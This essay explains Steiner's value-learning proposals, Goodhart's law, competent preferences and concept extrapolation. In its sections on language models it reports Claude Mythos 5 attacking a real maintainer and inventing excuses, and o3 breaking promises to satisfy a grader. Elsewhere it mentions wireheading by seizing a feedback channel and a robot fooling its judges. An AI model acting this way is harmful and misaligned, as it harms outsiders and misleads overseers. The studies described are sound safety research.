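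Someone then gives the AI descriptions such as "human values satisfied", which pick out a direction in the representation, and the AI chooses actions that move the world in that direction. In the comments, Steiner suggested the description "human values as of 2020", because an AI told to do what we want would try to change what we want. He hoped the representation would contain enough common sense that a small error in the direction wouldn't ruin the future. He thought this should have testable statistical consequences.

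Steiner presented the scheme as a post-mortem and found serious flaws in it. It might turn "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions, but he doubted that it would model people as they want to be modelled. Using a concept to choose actions also strains it far more than using it to translate sentences, a problem related to Goodhart's law. In his response to Armstrong, he argued that the shared representation wouldn't stay at the human level if the AI had plenty of resources and was trained for predictive power.

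A commenter raised the problem of wireheading, in which an AI tampers with the signal used to measure its performance. If the AI's goal amounts to receiving the text "you did what we wanted", its best plan may be to seize control of the channel that delivers it. Steiner agreed that this was serious and traced it to the matched examples, because the most accurate way to predict the descriptions in them is to recognise that they come from a keyboard.

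But the AI also learns which patterns language and the world have in common, and Steiner thought this would discourage it from seizing the text channel. Ordinary English would describe the result as something like "A swarm of nanomachines has been released to protect the text channel", not as people's values being satisfied. He then noticed that with unlimited computing power, this kind of learning would discover the keyboard too. He still expected it to keep track of the usual correspondence between descriptions and reality, but said he needed to think about whether that was enough to prevent tampering.

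Rohin Shah liked the general idea of getting an AI to understand common sense and then giving it instructions. He expected ordinary machine learning research to supply the common sense, whatever the AI's design, and thought the hard part was using it to interpret instructions correctly. He worried less than many people about an AI taking an instruction to extremes, because understanding what we mean includes knowing that we don't mean the extreme version. But he noted that the scheme had no protection against Goodhart's law and didn't obviously address metaethics, here meaning questions about what makes values right and how they should change.

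Later systems have made narrow versions of the idea work. *VLM-RM* (2023) used a model trained on pictures and captions to provide rewards, so a simulated robot could learn a task from a sentence like "a humanoid robot kneeling". Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues built GenRL, which turns a written or visual prompt into a target inside a learned model of the world and practises reaching it there. This is quite close to Steiner's design, but whether a robot is kneeling is easy to judge. Steiner said it's much harder to get a camera that looks for cats on request to look for what's best in life.

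### What language models have since shown

Steiner ended his post about the strawberry by promising to consider whether prompting GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time, with "Q: What does the human want? A:" could solve AI safety. Today's models answer ordinary questions of this kind well, much as Shah expected.

This is also some evidence against Steiner's worry about prediction, because language models get most of their early training from predicting text. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that training on so much human writing plausibly gives models human-like representations, because they have to understand early on what people mean by words such as "honesty". People used human concepts to write the text, so those concepts help to predict it. Steiner's argument looks too pessimistic for systems that learn mainly from text, but he was thinking of an AI with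 huge resources that also had to predict the physical world, and current models don't show what would happen in that case.

A model that can state what people want may still not act on it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated hacking exercise with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

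To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) went back to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every sample when allowed to continue. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

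Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test, so its restraint is hard to interpret.

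While working on the task, Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, which makes it less clear that it knew the attack was wrong and went ahead anyway. Its reasons were poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training which favours finishing tasks caused it, but they lacked the information about training to check. If they're right, the model's goal seems to have distorted its picture of the people involved, whereas Steiner wanted that picture to guide the plan.

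Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether a model follows its developers' wishes or its grader's when it believes they conflict. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. It normally rewards what the developers want, so nobody can tell which of the two the model is following. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other's the roles were reversed. The documents described each party's preferences but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

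The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about twice as high in the first case as in the second for the early version, and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. In one example, the late version recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as a serious failure, but reasoned that the grader would run tests, and broke its promise.

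This result comes from one training run and fairly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also assumes that the documents' idea of a "grader" matches something in the model. Højmark and colleagues think any capable model would benefit from representing its users, developers and grader, but admit that a lot of reinforcement learning could change a model's concepts until ordinary documents no longer match them. This resembles Steiner's worry about the native ontology.

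Neither study tests whether human values are unique, because any sensible description of the people involved would show that the maintainer didn't want to be attacked and the supervisor wanted the promise kept. The studies do support Steiner's requirement that an AI's model of what people want must be connected to its choices, since being able to answer a question about people correctly didn't reliably change what these AI models did.

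### Another reason to reject the true utility function

Spizzirri also denies that people have a true utility function, but he argues from the nature of values rather than from the fact that several descriptions can fit the same person. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. A utility function, by contrast, requires any two outcomes to be equally good or one to be better than the other.

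Philosophers often illustrate the difficulty with a small improvement. Suppose someone can't rank a settled life near their family, A, against an adventurous life abroad, B. A slightly nicer kitchen would improve A, but the person may still be unable to rank the improved A against B. No utility function u fits this, because u(A) = u(B) and u(A with the kitchen) > u(A) imply u(A with the kitchen) > u(B).

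Either problem can occur without the other. A thermostat has no conflicting values, but Steiner can still ask whether it wants a warm house or a warm sensor. If everyone agreed on one way to describe a person, Steiner's problem would go away, but that person might still be unable to rank A and B. Spizzirri also criticises CIRL because the AI in such a game can be unsure *which* utility function the person has, but can't represent the possibility that the person doesn't have one.

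An AI could keep several scales and discard an option only when another is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. Spizzirri replies that to choose among the rest, it would have to weight the values after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time. He thinks an AI that picks arbitrarily can no longer be called aligned with human values, but this seems too strong. If neither of two options is better, picking one at random doesn't go against any ranking the person has. Unlike Steiner's, his case also depends on Berlin being right that some values are incommensurable, which many philosophers dispute.

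Spizzirri instead wants a system whose values never become a fixed target. Retraining on newer preferences isn't enough for him, because the AI still pursues a fixed goal between updates. Its dealings with people would have to be able to change the concepts it uses to understand values. Steiner similarly suggested that what an AI learns from people might change how it treats everything it knows about their values. But Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a system, and a system that can revise its concepts of value can also revise them badly.

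## Would what the AI learned hold up in unfamiliar situations?

Steiner doubts it, warning that any story about human desires depends on the environment and that people choose between such stories by intuition, which often misleads them. An AI that plans with one of these stories will compare a huge number of possible futures and pick whichever scores best. The model of a person who wants fresh fruit already fails once Doritos are available, and a powerful AI could create far stranger things. Steiner leaves the details to Scott Alexander's essay.

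### Where the train lines split

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* starts with the fact that grip strength and arm strength are strongly correlated, but the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip. If both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.7, people whose arm strength is four standard deviations above average, about 32 in a million, will typically have a grip 2.8 standard deviations above average. That is a very strong grip, but about 2,600 people in a million have one at least as strong. We can call someone "strong" for most purposes without saying which kind of strength we mean, but we have to specify it to name the strongest person alive.

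Alexander thinks happiness is a similar bundle that includes how people feel in the moment, how much positive emotion they have, and how meaningful their lives are. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated everywhere, not just at the extremes, because the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal. A perfect trade-off seems unlikely, since a depressed person can lack both. But if the objection is even partly right, an AI that tried to make people happy would have to choose between kinds of happiness in ordinary life too.

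Alexander then compares morality to the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Several lines share the same track as far as West Oakland, so a passenger going no further can take any of them. After that they split and end up on opposite sides of the map. Everyday moral questions are like the shared track, because utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all agree that we should donate to charity and not rob the poor, though for different reasons. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism leads to filling the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality to singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and rule-based morality to requiring everyone to be a libertarian. The split also happens within one person, whose intuitions may pull in all of these directions at once.

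One reader pointed out that few people had to face such questions before modern technology. Jesuits and Confucians who met in China could roughly agree on what a prudent man was like, but neither tradition had to deal with factory farming. If new technology takes people past the junction, an AI that invents technology quickly will get them there sooner.

### Is this just distributional shift?

A commenter under *Humans aren't agents* thought that Alexander had more or less described distributional shift. Much of machine learning theory assumes that a system will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. LessWrong's *Distributional Shifts* explains that in practice the new data usually come from a somewhat different distribution. The commenter suspected that many AI safety problems come down to distributional shift. If a model of human values is unreliable in unfamiliar situations,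 the plan it scores highest is probably an unfamiliar one, because the model makes its largest errors on unfamiliar plans and a search for the highest score will find the plans it scores too highly.

A much longer debate took place under Steiner's post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). A commenter argued that any very capable AI will need algorithms that generalise well, so those algorithms will exist by the time anyone needs them for value learning. The commenter asked what problem would then be left.

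Steiner argued that how a value generalises depends on the level at which the AI describes it. Today, an AI would choose much the same treatments whether it described a person as wanting to be healthy or as wanting their organs to keep working as they do now. With better technology, someone who wanted to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to keep their organs would object. Everyday data doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions. Steiner added that no algorithm can extract the right generalisation from data alone. For example, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, helps with image recognition because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and the real boundaries usually are smooth. Engineers supplied that knowledge, and somebody would have to supply the equivalent for human values.

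The commenter replied that people learn the values of foreigners, whose brains encode things differently. Steiner thought they do this by learning the foreigners' concepts, largely through conversation, and would do much worse if they saw only a snippet of the foreigners' behaviour. He also accepted that people who agree on every everyday case can disagree widely about trolley problems or visions of utopia.

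He then distinguished three things that "generalise well" could mean for an AI trained on people's answers to moral questions:

- **Same distribution.** The AI predicts answers to more questions of the kind it was trained on. Most work on image and text classification aims at this.
- **New situations.** The AI predicts answers to questions unlike any in its training. Steiner's example is a program that learns to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary and then has to convert 21 or 33.
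- **Better than the training data.** The AI gives better answers than the flawed ones it learned from, as a program might learn from human demonstrations to play Atari games at a superhuman level. This usually requires a model of the human expert.

In binary, every number up to 20 fits in five digits, and so does 21, but 33 needs six. A program that had learned only which digit goes in each of five places couldn't write 33, however accurate it was on numbers up to 20. Steiner argues that progress on the same distribution won't automatically produce the other two abilities.

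The commenter agreed that new situations were the important case, and thought an AI could reach better-than-human answers by asking people questions. The AI would find every generalisation that seemed reasonable, invent cases where they lead to different answers, and ask people about those cases until few generalisations were left. It wouldn't have to generalise perfectly, as long as it could tell when its models might not apply and ask. In the health example, it could ask whether the person would accept a mechanical heart that worked better than their own.

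Steiner objected that people are unreliable about unfamiliar cases too. They say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image, and they struggle to compare two complicated futures. An AI that asks about whatever it's least sure of may end up asking the questions people answer worst, and treat the answers as strong evidence. Steiner therefore wants the AI to model the person answering, including how they go wrong, rather than simply do what they say.

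The commenter thought this proved too much, because if nobody can be trusted with these judgements, nobody can be trusted to build the AI either. As for whether a faithful computer copy of a benevolent person would be safe to put in charge, Steiner guessed that the copy would just keep working on the alignment problem, which might help but would pass the problem on. He had meant a program that only reproduces people's decisions, the way an image classifier reproduces their labels, rather than a copy of a whole person.

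The commenter is right that this has the form of distributional shift. But 33 has a correct binary representation whether or not the program finds it. If Steiner is right about values, there may be no correct answer about the cyborg for a better algorithm to find until somebody decides how to extend "healthy". Asking people is still useful, but in such cases their answers partly create the value the AI is trying to learn.

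### Goodhart's law without true values

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it strongly. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives test scores for education and step counts for health as examples of such measures. If schools do whatever raises scores on a particular 100-question test, they may teach only those 100 answers.

The usual account compares V, the true value of each outcome, with U, a proxy that has matched V in the past. An outcome with a very high U can have a low V because the high score was partly luck, because the outcome is so extreme in other ways that the old correlation no longer holds, or because somebody raised U without affecting V, as students do when they memorise answers. In value learning, U is what the AI has learned and V is what people really want. Unless the two match almost perfectly, strong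 optimisation seems bound to go wrong.

Steiner set out to write about AI designs that escape this problem, but came to think he was talking nonsense, because people have no true values V. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a five-post series he began in August 2021 and later rewrote, he calls the usual account Absolute Goodhart and proposes a version called Relative Goodhart. It replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values, and the true values with other reasonable models of the same person, especially those that seem obvious when we reason in words. Under this version, making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values is often bad according to others. Its practical advantage is that an AI can compare models with one another, whereas nobody can look up V.

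A commenter objected that this misunderstood why people assume a V. They assume it to grant the other side as much as possible, the commenter argued, because that makes an argument for impossibility stronger. If optimising a proxy is dangerous even when true values exist, it is still dangerous when they don't. Steiner answered that he wanted a way to talk about misalignment without a single standard for judging the results. The commenter's argument justifies assuming a V when Goodhart's law is used as a warning, but it doesn't help someone designing an AI, who would still be trying to match a function that Steiner thinks doesn't exist.

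### What counts as a bad outcome

If there are no true values, it's less obvious what makes an outcome bad. *Competent Preferences*, the second post, starts with dolphin trainers who gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool. The dolphins began hoarding rubbish and tearing it up to get more fish. We can see at once that this isn't what the trainers wanted, even though nobody has written down their utility function.

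Steiner explains this by saying that the trainers have a competent preference for a clean pool, meaning that treating them as agents who want one predicts what they do in many different situations. One possible measure is the number of bits of information a model saves in predicting someone, minus the number needed to state the model. If assuming a preference for a clean pool saved 50 bits and took 10 to state (invented numbers), it would score 40. The model must treat the person as something like an agent, with roughly human limitations. Otherwise the best model might contain no preferences, like the model that describes the thermostat by its voltages. When the evidence overwhelmingly favours one preference over its opposite, as it does here, Steiner calls the preference one-sided, and an AI that violates it has done something bad in the ordinary sense.

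This isn't enough for harder cases. A person can have a competent preference for bacon and another for staying slim, so every possible future violates at least one preference. People also care deeply about some things they are confused about, and a preference can be important to them without predicting much. The most awkward case is when an AI proposes something people can't evaluate consistently. Steiner's example is uploading people's minds to computers by a process that destroys their brains. Similar people might disagree about this, and the same person might have reached a different view by reading the same books in a different order, so there may be no competent preference for the AI to violate.

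Steiner thinks that in such cases we judge the AI by how it reached its proposal. People have preferences about how an AI should interpret their preferences and settle conflicts between them, and he includes these among meta-preferences. In the fourth post, *Models Modeling Models*, he gives the example of liking both dancing and the taste of sugar. "I like dancing" belongs to a model of his life in which dancing is an activity that takes up part of a day, as a bus ride does. "I like tasting sugar" belongs to a model made of momentary sensations. An AI that compared the two badly might have him stay at home eating sugar for the rest of his life. This would satisfy a real preference but combine it with his others in a way he would reject.

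Another commenter suggested saying more simply that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict. In a trolley problem, for example, a dislike of killing conflicts with a wish to save lives. Steiner liked the rephrasing but not the picture of a person as a few dozen inner agents who bargain with each other. He imagines something more like 10,000 overlapping models, most of which don't bargain with each other, just as two descriptions of the same thermostat don't.

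### Choosing a plan when the models disagree

A preference, like an approximation in physics, has a domain of validity, and Steiner suggests that this could be the range of situations in which many reasonable models of the person roughly agree about it. An example with invented numbers, which isn't Steiner's, shows how an AI might use this. Suppose three models of one person score two plans as follows:

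| | Familiar plan | Exotic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 20 |
| Model B | 6 | −10 |
| Model C | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Worst case | 5 | −10 |

An AI that used only model A would choose the exotic plan, while one that used the average or the worst case would choose the familiar plan. But averaging isn't a reliable form of caution. If model A's score for the exotic plan were 24 instead of 20, the plan's average would rise to 6 and it would win, even though models B and C still scored the familiar plan higher. Doubling all of model A's scores would also make the exotic plan win, with an average of 11.3 against 7.3, even though doubling doesn't change how model A ranks the plans. Steiner acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to compare preferences across models.

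Steiner's example has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them score a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the last scores it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that used the average would serve the strange meal. Steiner therefore favours rules that give pessimistic scores more weight than optimistic ones, or that penalise a plan when some models score it far above the rest. He doesn't commit to a formula, and he doesn't require the AI to consider only the worst case.

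Whether true values exist matters most here. If exactly one of the three models were correct and the AI didn't know which, then under standard decision theory it should weight each model's score by the probability that the model was correct and add up the results. Steiner agrees this would be right if the AI were uncertain about a fact. But he thinks there is no fact about which model is correct, so people are free to want a more cautious rule, and he expects most do. The AI would then have to learn this preference for caution as another meta-preference. He admits this is circular, since the AI needs some way to interpret people before it can learn how they want to be interpreted, but he finds the circularity acceptable.

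Too much caution can rule out good plans. A strict worst-case rule would reject a plan that scored 20, 20 and 4 in favour of the familiar plan, because its lowest score is 4 and the familiar plan's is 5. That gives up a large gain on models A and B to avoid losing two points on model C. A single badly made model could also be enough to rule out a plan. Quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the best 20% of ordinary actions, avoid strange extremes but are too weak for problems that people find hard. Steiner says that refusing to leave familiar territory could be a serious drawback for anyone who wanted to renovate the galaxy, and a commenter added that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want the AI to invent new technology.

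Another reader proposed training several models from different starting points and treating a situation as safe when their scores for it are close. This is easy to try with current methods. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so their scores can be close even when all of them are wrong.

In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner concludes that an AI only has to land somewhere in the "fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", rather than hit a single tiny target. He also denies that the strange futures where the models disagree contain some indescribable heaven. He thinks the AI would find that the idea of human preferences no longer works there, and that this is bad in itself. This is his most debatable claim, because although disagreement between models does show that our present descriptions are failing, people have sometimes entered situations that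 their ancestors' values didn't cover and been glad of it.

He then considers how well existing safety proposals would work. Having people check everything the AI does works as long as they understand it, but in one experiment a robot that was supposed to pick up a ball fooled its human judges by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. Limits on large side effects help keep the world familiar, but they give the AI little information about how people want to be interpreted. An AI that imitated human reasoning would do well on most of Steiner's criteria, though he worries that it would stop being recognisably human if its designers made it much more capable.

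### Extending a concept after it breaks

Armstrong's later work starts from the same breakdown but asks how to get past it. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he calls the breakdown of a model's concepts "model splintering" and the extension of a concept beyond that point "concept extrapolation". For example, physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity but is clearly continuous with the earlier one. Armstrong wants an AI to be able to extend concepts that matter to people in the same way. Steiner cites his remark that Goodhart's law is model splintering for values.

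An online discussion of such methods included this example. Suppose a program learns to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, but every smile in its training pictures comes with a red bar and every frown with a blue one. It could have learned either the expression or the colour. A cautious program would find both possibilities and test them on a frown with a red bar and a smile with a blue one. This is much like the commenter's proposal to ask people about cases where the candidate generalisations disagree. It works here because anyone can recognise a smile, but nobody can settle the cyborg case by looking at a picture.

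Steiner said that much of *Reducing Goodhart* was closer to Armstrong's ideas than to his own, including the view that preferences are underdefined and that it's fine to resolve them in a way that seems good to us. They differ mostly on what to do next. Armstrong is keener to build imperfect models of people with current tools, whereas Steiner would rather look for new methods that let an AI learn the whole structure of those models. A commenter suggested that we trust our own future judgement in strange situations because we have no alternative. Steiner disagreed, saying he wouldn't trust his own evaluation of a situation chosen to make his evaluations weird, and that he would want a trustworthy AI to consider such situations and decide to avoid them.

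A later reader who endorsed the series compared value learning to a soft science, in which researchers don't trust a theory beyond the range where they have tested it. This suggests that an AI could be cautious without always staying within familiar situations, because experiments can widen the range. It could introduce an unfamiliar technology on a small scale, see how people live with it, and update its models before going further. That would work for changes people can undo, provided living with them doesn't alter the judgement people use to assess them, as heroin does.
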